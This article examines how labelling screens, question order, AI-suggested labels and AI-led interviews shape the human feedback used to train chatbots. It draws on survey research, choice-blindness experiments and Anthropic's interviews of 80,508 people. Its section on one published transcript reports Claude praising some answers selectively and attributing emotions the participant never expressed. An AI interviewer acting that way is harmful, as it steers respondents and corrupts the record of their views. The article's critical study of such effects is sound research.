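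According to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which the paper interprets as indecision. Some judgments of chatbot outputs are fairly stable, though. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people were highly consistent when they rated the similarity of two responses again after a long delay and in reverse order, but judging similarity doesn't require deciding which response is better.

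### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice with the opposite one. The method comes from a 2005 study in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained, often in detail, why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

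People notice more swaps when the answers concern their own moral views. In a 2012 survey on moral issues, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed some of the participants' answers. Participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes, and many defended the reversed position. In a 2013 experiment, false feedback about people's political answers also shifted how they intended to vote, so these changes can outlast the conversation.

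Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 contexts from Anthropic's public preference data and chose the better of two responses to each. For ten of the 20, a new page then showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. It didn't label the response A or B or show the other one, so participants had to rely on memory.

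Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and the rest went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 detected none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The page instead showed one that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Participants' explanations of undetected swaps were similar in length and timing to their explanations of real choices.

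The true share of missed swaps is probably below 91%. Two AI raters counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this wasn't the response they had selected, so criticising it wasn't enough. Nine people who had never objected later described the swapping in a questionnaire. Others gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered something about it. A paid participant who suspects a glitch or thinks they clicked the wrong button may well find it easier to carry on than to object.

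The participants may also have cared little which response was better. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu's experiment can't show whether participants missed a swap because their preference was weak, because they read carelessly, or because they forgot which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked.

Ordinary labelling doesn't secretly replace people's choices. The software records the response an annotator clicks on, and the label stays the same even if the annotator would later accept the opposite one. The 91% is therefore the chance that an annotator won't object after a swap, not the chance that a label is wrong. Suppose a software fault reversed 1% of labels and the developer asked annotators to check them all. At Wu's rate, they would catch only 9 of every 100 reversed labels, and 0.91% of all labels would still be wrong.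 If the fault had never occurred, the same annotators would have had no reversed labels to miss. (Wu also tested AI judges and deliberately mislabelled training data, but those experiments don't measure how often real labels are wrong.)

The experiment shows that a convincing reason is weak evidence of why somebody made a choice. An older experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson supports this. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

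This matters for projects that collect reasons along with choices, such as OpenAI's collective alignment study. An explanation may reflect what somebody noticed about a response after choosing it, but it can still be useful. The participant who praised a response for being specific and accurate probably does value accuracy, even though they had rejected that response and its accuracy can't have been the reason for their choice. A developer could use such comments to find out which qualities people approve of, but should be more careful about using them to explain a particular ranking.

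### What counts as a distorted answer

Calling an answer distorted implies that another answer would have been accurate. If Maria had never thought about medical chatbots before the survey, it isn't obvious what the accurate answer would be. Researchers compare answers with at least three things: a view the person already held, the judgment the person would reach after thinking it over, and what the person later does.

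Survey researchers have usually assumed that people hold stable views before they are asked. They rely on this assumption when they divide an answer into a view and some error, and when they compare remembered attitudes with earlier ones. Converse used the same standard when he concluded that some people had no view to report. Many engineers go further. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a single hidden "true preference", which they estimate from several annotators' conflicting votes. They describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but their method still scores annotators by how well they match it.

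This standard works well when people know what they want but the question keeps them from reporting it accurately, as when someone who prefers short answers misreads an instruction. It doesn't work when people had no preference before they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this by letting the hidden preference be one response, the other, or nothing. In the last case, the protocol has produced an answer rather than distorted a view, and there is no view to measure more accurately.

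Deliberative forums and moral graph elicitation, the method that produces values cards, aim for considered judgments, so a changed answer may be an improvement. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some people changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their reasons. Two participants, for instance, revised their view of whether a patient's dependents should count. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning and ignore those due to tiredness or distraction.

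It is hard to decide how much thinking is enough and who should guide it. Maria might support medical chatbots after an hour with a doctor who uses them and oppose them after an hour with a patient whom a chatbot misled. Both would count as considered answers. A developer who adopts this standard has to defend how people did their thinking, including what information they saw and whether they heard the other side.

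Economists have traditionally inferred preferences from what people choose when they bear the consequences. Survey researchers also check answers against later behaviour, since a genuine attitude should help predict what someone does. By this standard, Maria's support for medical chatbots is accurate if she later uses one when she is ill. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues also relied partly on behaviour, counting how many people returned their purchases.

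Behaviour is a poor guide to many of the values that developers ask about. People keep using products they wish they could give up, and someone who thinks chatbots should refuse to help stalkers may never have a chance to act on that view. The interview may also influence later behaviour. If it persuades Maria that she supports medical chatbots and she then starts using one, her behaviour will match her answer because the interview influenced both. The experiment on voting intentions suggests that this can happen.

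Under Slovic's approach, none of these standards has to reveal a single true preference, because different ways of asking may produce different preferences that are equally real. Oral historians such as Portelli are often comfortable with this. A developer has less freedom, because the model has to respond in some way to a question about medicine.

The same label can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose an annotator with no settled view picks a blunt response over a gentle one, favours the gentle one after discussing both, and then uses the blunt chatbot every day. The original choice distorted no prior view and correctly predicted the annotator's behaviour, but it conflicted with their considered judgment. A company that wants to predict which chatbot people will use has reason to keep the label, while one drafting rules for how chatbots should treat people has reason to prefer the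 later judgment.

Developers can sometimes identify a distortion without deciding what the correct answer was, by asking whether the respondent would accept the influence on their answer as a good reason. Hardly anyone who learned that they had chosen a response because it appeared on the right would want to keep the label on that basis, even if they had no view beforehand. But someone who changed their answer because a question reminded them of a sick relative might well want to keep the new answer.

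## How labelling screens, instructions and question order change labels

The labelling screen, the instructions and earlier items can influence labels even when no interviewer is present. For example, an annotator might pick a response because it appeared on the right. Annotators also use all three to work out what a question means, what to consider and which answers are possible.

### What can go wrong at each step

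The four steps that Eckman and colleagues apply to labelling are comprehension, retrieval, judgment (also called integration) and response (or mapping). They come from the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau and his co-authors. People can skip steps or return to an earlier one, as when the list of answers makes them reread the question.

At the comprehension step, an annotator deciding whether a chatbot's joke about nuns is harmful may take "harmful" to mean offensive when the developer meant dangerous. A definition helps only if people read it. Survey respondents tend to skip instructions and seldom click on links to definitions, especially when they think they already know the word. Three questions on OpenAI's InstructGPT labelling screen had extra information behind such links.

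At the retrieval step, the annotator considers whatever comes to mind, which depends partly on the examples in the instructions. When a survey question lists only common examples, people tend to leave out less common ones. If a developer illustrates harm with threats and slurs, an annotator may never consider mockery of religion.

Judgment takes effort, and many people settle for the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. The items people have just seen also affect how they judge the next one. After a run of vicious jokes, a mildly offensive one may seem harmless (a contrast effect) or nastier by association (an assimilation effect).

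At the response step, annotators have to fit their judgment to the available buttons. Leaving out a "don't know" button may matter less than expected. In a 2022 experiment, Jacob Beck and his co-authors gave half their annotators that option, but fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. People who have no view may not realise it, or may feel that the job is to give an answer. Follow-up questions can also change answers, because survey respondents who learn that "yes" leads to more questions sometimes start answering "no" to finish sooner.

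### Five screens for the same tweets

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a task's layout affects the labels people give. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, deciding whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each tweet was labelled by three people in each design.

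The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each design. They tested the models on 750 tweets held back from training, using labels from all five designs. The last two columns show balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50%.

| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
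|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

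The tweets were the same throughout, but the share labelled offensive varied by 7.4 percentage points and the share labelled hate speech by 6.7. Both shares were lowest when the two questions appeared on one screen. Kern and his co-authors suspect this design is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

They suggest that some people ticked the hate speech button, which came first, and moved on without considering the offensive language button. Seeing the two categories together may also have made people exaggerate the difference between them. The instructions could have contributed too, because they defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but also said that some tweets contain both. Someone who followed the definition literally would tick only one button when both appeared side by side.

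Survey researchers generally prefer separate yes-or-no questions to a list of boxes, because separate questions make people consider each option. Eckman and colleagues see the experiment as evidence that this advice also holds for labelling. But separate questions can also encourage acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. The extra labels from the separate screens could therefore come from closer attention or from acquiescence, and we can't tell which from the shares alone.

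The differences in labels carried over to the models trained on them. The model trained on one-screen labels was the least accurate at predicting offensive language, even on test labels collected with the same one-screen design. The other four models' predictions of offensive language agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the one-screen model's at only 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Since those four agreed so closely, chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the gap.

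These accuracy scores measure how well a model predicts other annotators' labels, so they can't establish which screen came closest to what people really thought. Kern and colleagues don't name a best design.

### The order of questions and items

In the same experiment, annotators usually found less of whatever they looked for second. Those who checked all their tweets for offensive language before checking for hate speech labelled 59.0% as offensive, compared with 54.4% for those who checked for hate speech first. The drops for hate speech were smaller. Kern and his co-authors suspect that annotators got tired or bored when they saw the same 50 tweets again, though they didn't test this.

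Beck, Eckman and co-authors found a related trend in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024). The later a tweet appeared, the less likely annotators were to flag it as hateful or offensive. The experiment's design didn't let them test why. Annotators may have become tired, or the earlier tweets may have made later ones seem mild. They may also have learned to apply the definitions more accurately, in which case the later labels would be better.

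*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) suggests a possible cause. An annotator who was scoring texts for a second time noticed a contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, this person tended to give the next ones lower scores than they might have received after more objective texts. This is one person's impression, but few labelling projects record such impressions.

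Showing items in random order keeps any one tweet from always appearing late in a session, but it doesn't remove the order effect from the dataset. If annotators flag fewer tweets as they go on, a project with long sessions will still get fewer flags than one with short sessions. Random order also isn't possible in active learning, where software chooses the next items to help the model most. Annotators might then see many difficult items in a row, and a developer could mistake the effect of the sequence for a property of the items.

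### Checking an AI's suggestion

Developers can save time by having a model suggest each label and asking a person to check it, but this makes the suggestion part of the question. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 crowdworkers and ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, participants saw a figure supposedly suggested by an AI and said whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

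The researchers randomly varied three parts of the task: whether people who rejected a suggested figure had to type in the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

People who had to type in a correction rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions. They accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). After the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and time taken, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the drop in corrections remained. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss that the extra typing had made people more willing to accept the AI's answer.

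Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, which is worse than a coin toss, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. People can check a digit by looking at the table, but they have to understand a rule to check it, and many apparently relied on the AI for that.

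A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes tended to accept more wrong suggestions and be less accurate. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but did better overall. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics might explain their performance. The bonus made no meaningful difference. Neither did the accuracy of the first three suggestions, so even a run of early errors didn't make people more careful.

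All participants saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed their answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included a group without suggestions and used a task with more room for interpretation. In their study, 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccination, with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept a theme if at least three had chosen it.

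Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the screen disclosed that they came from an AI. The tag for people who based their vaccination decision on data went from 4 quotes without suggestions to 19 with them. The suggestions would therefore have changed what a researcher using the tags concluded about how much New Yorkers relied on data when they decided to get vaccinated.

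The suggestions also made annotators look more reliable. Only 8% of GPT-4's tags were chosen by all five annotators when they worked without suggestions, compared with 38% when the screen highlighted the tags in advance. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster. The higher agreement isn't evidence that the tags were better, because everyone had seen the same suggestions. Some of the added tags could still be improvements, since GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people had overlooked.

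### Habits that a model can learn

An annotator may label hundreds of items, so a personal habit, such as treating sarcasm as harmless, can affect many of them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these habits from other sources of error. In simplified form,

label = truth + *d* + *a* + *e*

where *d* is the difficulty of the item, *a* is the annotator's stable tendency, and *e* is an accident of the moment, such as a distraction.

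They estimated these parts from a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs. Treating the consensus as the truth, they found a variance of 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds of labelling. By the usual conversion for this kind of model, the annotators account for about 2% of the total variance. This is similar to typical figures for survey interviewers, but four people are far too few for a reliable estimate.

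A model can learn annotators' habits if those habits show up in the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three datasets whose annotators had written the examples themselves. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person had written 24% of the examples, and BERT could usually recognise that person's work. Adding a code to each question to identify its writer raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%.

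The model was 12 to 23 points less accurate on questions by five writers it hadn't trained on than on a random selection of the same size. To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved a few examples from each of the most productive writers into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of each writer's work rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so difficulty can't have been the whole explanation. Accuracy changed little in the third dataset, which was much larger and less dominated by a few writers.

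Annotators who only click on a response leave no writing style, so these results don't transfer directly to preference data. Their habits could still matter if particular people label particular topics. For example, if one unusually strict annotator labels most of the medical conversations, the model may learn that medical advice is harmful, because it isn't given the annotators' identities. Assigning conversations at random would spread that strictness thinly across every topic.

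An annotator can affect all of their labels in the same way, just as a survey interviewer can affect every interview. If annotators account for 2% of the variance in labels, the formula for interviewers implies that 1,000 labels from one person estimate an average only about as precisely as 48 independent labels. But developers usually want a model that predicts labels for new items, and the formula doesn't measure how much worse those predictions will be.

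The comparison also fails for the more basic reason that annotators give their own answers. An interviewer's influence on somebody else's answer is normally an error, but differences between annotators may be what a developer wants to learn. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that conservative annotators are less likely than others to flag anti-Black language. At least one group is making mistakes if the task is to apply a fixed definition, but both groups' answers count if the task is to find out what people consider offensive. In that case, the developer has to make sure the pool of annotators resembles the public.

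That is difficult because annotators choose their tasks and often work for as long as they like. Eckman and her co-authors imagine a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. The cyclist may be especially keen to label photographs of possible violations, and also quick to see a violation where others don't.

### Facts, interpretations and values

Whether a joke is offensive may have no single right answer, unlike whether a table gives a company's emissions as 533 tonnes. For questions like the one about the joke, Chew and colleagues give each annotator a personal truth and count an error only when annotators fail to apply their own standard. They tried this with the sentence pairs by counting an error when annotators rejected their own label and explanation two months later. The variance between annotators rose from 0.09 to 1.41, or about 30% of the total, and the variance between items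 fell almost to zero. The figures are rough because there were so few annotators, but the size of an annotator effect clearly depends on what a developer counts as a mistake.

The emissions experiment covers only questions of fact. For the New York quotes, annotators interpreted what other people valued rather than stating their own values. Labelling tweets as offensive comes closer to a value judgment, though those annotators had a definition to follow. In surveys, wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts, so the effects could well be larger when developers ask how a chatbot should behave. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly predicts that people's choices will be stable when one response is clearly better, and less stable when the choice depends on values.

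Direct tests on preference data are scarce. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that interface design and training changed which sequences of actions people said they preferred, even though the underlying rewards stayed the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, calls designing these interfaces "more of an art than a science" because researchers have hardly studied the effect of subtle changes.

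The most relevant recent evidence on values is *Activating the Annotator* (2026), which tested an extra step before labelling meant to draw on people's lived experience. The 60 people who completed this step gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the 44 who went straight to the task. The first group's ratings of the same item also varied more, though this may be partly because more people in that group rated each item.

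Even people without the relevant lived experience gave higher ratings, at 3.08 compared with 2.68. The step may have helped them imagine how the material would affect someone else, which a developer might welcome. It may also have made them think they were supposed to find harm.

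## Interviews conducted by AI systems

A labelling screen shows every annotator the same questions. An AI interviewer, a language model prompted to question people, writes each question after reading the previous answer. Both can influence people through the wording and order of questions, but an AI interviewer, like a human one, can also influence them through what it follows up, praises or drops. The largest project of this kind uses Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that Anthropic set up to ask people about AI.

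### Planning, interviewing and analysis

Anthropic (2025) describes a process for interviews by Claude that has three stages. First, researchers write a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) with the research goal, advice on good interviewing and their hypotheses about the participants. Claude uses it to draft questions and a planned order, and the researchers edit the draft. Claude then interviews each person in a chat window for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adding its own follow-up questions. Finally, Claude and a human researcher use the transcripts to answer the research questions and pick out quotations. A separate AI tool groups the material into themes and counts how many people raised each one.

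Giving an AI interviewer the study's hypotheses is risky. If one hypothesis is that people worry about their jobs, for example, the interviewer may probe for that worry and move on quickly from other topics.

In Anthropic's first test, Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. All 125 creatives mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work. People rarely all raise the same topic unprompted, so Claude may well have brought it up. Other researchers can check this in the transcripts, which Anthropic published.

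The test also let Anthropic compare participants' descriptions of their AI use with data on actual use. In the test, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentative, meaning they collaborate with it on a task, and 35% as automative, meaning it does the task for them. In Anthropic's earlier analysis of real conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation.

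Anthropic offers several possible explanations. The two groups of people may differ. People may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which would make their use more collaborative than it appears in the chat, or they may use other companies' AI for other tasks. They may also describe their habits inaccurately, or see their use as more collaborative than it looks from outside.

One figure is also a share of people, while the other is a share of tasks. Suppose 100 professionals each do the same number of tasks, and 65 of them collaborate with AI on 60% of their tasks while the other 35 collaborate on 23%. Then 65% can truthfully say they mainly collaborate, although only 47% of all tasks are collaborative (0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.23 = 0.47). The gap alone doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their work.

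Some people may still have said that AI only helps them because they expected disapproval for using it. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker kept quiet about using it after a colleague said they hated AI. Anthropic lists social desirability bias and imperfect recall among the possible causes, and warns that people may have answered differently because they knew an AI was asking them about AI. It also notes that the sample was mostly Western and that crowdworkers may be unusually positive about AI.

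### 80,508 interviews in a week

On 4 December 2025, the day it published the first test, Anthropic began inviting people with personal Claude accounts to take part in a second study. Within a week, 80,508 people had taken part, in 70 languages and 159 countries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, says the company believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Shoah Foundation's archive and a World Bank project on poverty each included about 60,000 people. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* says this comparison needs care because the earlier projects differed in depth and stakes. The average Shoah Foundation testimony is longer than anything a participant could type in 15 minutes.

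The main questions came in this order:

1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?
3. Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision?
4. Could AI develop in ways that would be contrary to your vision or values?

Many people answered the second question with a wish to be more productive. When Claude asked what achieving this would make possible, other priorities came up. Someone who wanted AI to automate emails turned out to want more time with family. A respondent in Colombia said AI had recently let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

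Anthropic treats the later answer as the real one, writing that the wish about emails was "in actuality" a wish for family time. But asking people what productivity is for tends to make them name some other goal, since few people want to be efficient for its own sake. The question doesn't determine which goal they name, though. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a blog post containing a participant's full transcript, Claude asked what handing over research and planning would free the participant to do. The participant talked about more creative work and never mentioned family.

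Claude's follow-up questions affect the published percentages because Anthropic's software assigned each person a single main wish. It put 19% under "professional excellence" and 11% under "time freedom". If Claude had stopped after the first answer, professional excellence would presumably have had a higher share and time freedom a lower one. The Next Web reported that the most common answer was close to "give me my life back", which is true only if several categories are combined. Time freedom, life management and financial independence total 34%. The first answer and the later one both matter to a developer, because a person who wants help with emails in order to get home earlier still wants the emails done well.

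### Asking about hopes before fears

Anthropic concludes that hope and fear coexist within people instead of dividing them into camps. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The published percentages fit this pattern: 16% mentioned emotional support, 12% mentioned dependence and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have mentioned both.

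The company acknowledges that its interview asked for a positive vision first and then for developments that would run against it, which may have led people to dwell on such tensions and on the positive side. It argues that an effect of the interview's structure should be about equally strong across topics. Instead, people mentioned a benefit and the matching harm together 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as chance would predict, depending on the topic.

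This defence is only partly convincing. The fourth question asks people to think of something contrary to their own vision, which is easier for some visions than for others. Someone who turns to AI for comfort can readily imagine relying on it too much, but there is no equally obvious fear for someone who wants to start a business with AI to mention. The same question could therefore produce many matching pairs on one topic and few on another. Talkative people also mention more of everything, which would push all these ratios up. The variation suggests that the topics matter, but it doesn't show how many fears people would have raised if Claude had asked about fears first.

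Question format probably affected which fears ranked highest, because people shown a list can pick worries they wouldn't have thought to mention. The most common concern in the interviews was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%). In the YouGov survey that Anthropic commissioned in the same season, Americans picked fears from a list, and job loss came first at 64%. The two groups differ, since everyone Claude interviewed already used AI. But even among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, while about 25% of the North Americans Claude interviewed raised jobs or the economy.

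The same problem affects anything that analysts infer from the transcripts. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to infer people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains from passing remarks. Forty-two percent of respondents gave no clear sign of whether AI had made them more productive. Anthropic advises confirming the findings with surveys that ask about these things directly.

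### Praise and paraphrase in one transcript

In the blogger's transcript, Claude's opening questions match those in *Anthropic Research Study*, another participant's published transcript, which suggests a shared script. Its follow-ups are more personal. When the blogger described wanting to be "the conductor of the symphony", Claude called this a powerful image and returned to it in most of its later replies. It also called one answer "beautifully articulated" and another "a profound insight".

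Researchers who build tests for AI interviewers disagree on whether praising an answer is a fault. *SparkMe* (2026) defines a leading question broadly enough to include any remark that evaluates the answer, but *InterviewPlayground* (2026) scores leading questions separately from supportive remarks such as thanks, empathy and encouragement. Praise can get people to say more, which is a good reason to use it. It does more harm if the interviewer praises some opinions and not others, because respondents may learn which ones are welcome.

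In this interview, Claude gave no praise when the blogger argued that language models won't lead to superintelligence. It briefly acknowledged "some broader concerns" and went back to an earlier topic. When the blogger described a success with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude called it "a great example". But it also told the blogger that their criticism of tools that rewrite users' prompts highlighted "something really interesting", so this one transcript can't establish a bias towards the company. Anthropic could look for a pattern across all 80,508 interviews.

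Near the end, Claude asked whether the blogger had anything else to add. The blogger then described a period of stress and illness when a chatbot had encouraged them to keep spiralling, and said they had been "in a pretty bad mental space for a few days". Some of the most serious material came last, as it did when a widow told Portelli about men's advances after he had run out of questions. The blogger shared this even though Claude had asked at the start that they not share private matters such as health details.

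Claude replied that this sounded frightening and called it "losing your sense of self". The blogger had used neither expression. They didn't object, and Claude's closing summary again described them as having lost themselves. The experiments on false memories give some reason to avoid suggesting emotions that the interviewee hasn't mentioned, though nothing indicates that the blogger's memory changed.

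Paraphrases can also affect the analysis if software reads both sides of the conversation. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) finds that models classifying people from transcripts of clinical interviews relied on a small subset of the interviewer's turns. The transcripts include questions such as how long ago the person was diagnosed, which let a model guess that the person has a diagnosis without using anything they said. Software that counts fears in Anthropic's transcripts could make a similar mistake if it attributes the interviewer's word "frightening" to the respondent.

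### How Anthropic may use the answers

Anthropic tells people interviewed in December 2025 that it will use their responses to do research, improve its models and services, and publish results. It keeps the interviews for up to five years. At the end of the blogger's interview, Claude said that Anthropic would use the findings to "build Claude in a way that reflects what we've learned". When Anthropic announced the tool, it more specifically suggested that the conversations could help improve Claude's character and training process. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says that it may use responses "for research and improvements" and may combine them with summaries of how the person uses Claude.

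These statements allow for two uses of the interviews. Anthropic could train a model on the transcripts, which might make Claude's own questions and paraphrases part of the training data. Or its staff could read the findings and decide what to change, as they appear to have done in planning a follow-up study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing. In the second case, a person could notice that a finding depends on how Claude asked its questions.

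### Whether people are franker with a machine

In November 2026, the Irish Times ran an article on whether people answer survey questions differently when a chatbot asks them (*Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?*). The usual argument is that people have less reason to impress a machine. That argument fits the earlier experiment with live and recorded video interviews, in which people disclosed less to a live interviewer. But a chatbot, unlike a recording, can respond to an embarrassing answer.

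*MimiTalk* (2025), which compares interviews led by people and by AI, reports that participants spoke more frankly to the AI about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI, but gave human interviewers richer examples, including specific bad experiences and detailed negative feelings. A developer who wants to know what people are ashamed of and what has hurt them might therefore need both kinds of interview.

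MimiTalk also reports that people expressed 40–80% trust in AI when an AI interviewed them and 30–70% when a person did. They may have been polite to the AI, or a person may have drawn out more of the bad experiences that lower trust. If this difference holds generally, a company that uses AI to ask people how much they trust AI will get answers that are too favourable, or at least more favourable than a human interviewer would get.

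Other evidence on disclosure is mostly about comfort. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most respondents felt at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as money, crime and violence with an AI as with a person. Only six people felt more comfortable with the AI in the survey's second round, and none did in the first. People who feel comfortable may still not answer truthfully. A review, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), recommends AI voice interviewers for sensitive topics and for studies where follow-up questions and emotion aren't central. Interviews about values are often sensitive, but they depend on follow-up questions and usually involve some emotion.

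Being at ease with an interviewer may also make people put in less effort. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice chatbot interview 15 students about their use of AI, then had a person interview them about the experience. Some participants felt less social pressure with the chatbot but also elaborated less. The median answer length was nearly the same, at 18.4 words with the chatbot and 18.6 with the person, but the two interviews covered different topics, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

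The chatbot's questioning may explain some of the lack of depth. Of its 428 turns, 116 only acknowledged an answer, and 21 asked for an example or more detail. Although it was instructed to ask one question at a time, 66 of the 230 turns in which it asked anything contained more than one question, and participants often answered only the first. Zhang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model with a short prompt and present these figures as a snapshot of that version.

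The pilot study in *AInterviewer* (2026) randomly assigned only 40 people to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or an AI, and told them which it was. The AI asked far more questions because it wrote them faster. This is an advantage in a short interview, though a human interviewer who takes longer may be thinking about what to ask. A large randomized comparison of human and AI interviewers, in which they asked people how AI should behave, would give much better evidence, but no one appears to have published one.

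### Agreeing with an AI interviewer

People are usually happy to confirm that an AI has understood them. *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?* (2023) reports that participants showed high agreement with a model's summaries of what they had said, and describes this as promising for member checking. In Anthropic's test with professionals, 97% said the conversation had captured their thoughts well and 99% said they would recommend the format.

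These figures probably overstate how well the interviewers understood people. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, respondents confirmed many categories that human coders thought were wrong. The studies don't show whether people agree more readily with an AI than with a person. Disagreeing with a machine should be less awkward socially, but people may let its mistakes stand because they see no point in correcting it.

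In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed people in Germany about migration before they completed a standard survey on the same subject. Most felt that the interview captured their views much better than the survey did, but many said they would prefer the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers.

### Speaking and typing

Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak with an AI interviewer, type to it, or choose between the two. They analysed data from 571. They couldn't match the records of about a quarter of the participants because people had to type in an ID number, and others didn't finish. Dropout was highest among those required to speak, and most people who had a choice typed.

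| Median per interview | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the respondent | 556 | 222 |
| Words per sentence | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| Length in minutes | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Words per minute | 52 | 18 |

People who spoke said about two and a half times as much as people who typed in the same time. This may exaggerate the effect of speaking, because people who disliked talking to a computer were more likely to drop out. The voice and text interviewers also ran on different models, so Wuttke and colleagues present the results as a comparison of two systems, not of speech and typing alone. The longer spoken answers also may not reflect more thought. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that typing leads people to elaborate more deeply, although the typical typed sentence was only slightly longer.

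Typed answers shortened much more than spoken ones after about the tenth exchange. Anthropic's interviews took place in a chat window, where people could type or dictate, and the question about concerns came late. Anthropic notes that people may have made less effort by then. Tiredness could therefore have reduced the number of concerns they mentioned, in addition to any effect of asking about hopes first.

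A voice also gives the interviewer an apparent gender and accent. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, the economist Brian Jabarian says the AI interviewer he studies has a female voice, partly because people find it easier to talk to. He adds that a developer could match its accent to the respondent's country. If, for example, a British voice interviews British people and an Indian voice interviews Indians, differences between the groups could be harder to interpret, as they could be with matched human interviewers.

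### One interviewer for everyone

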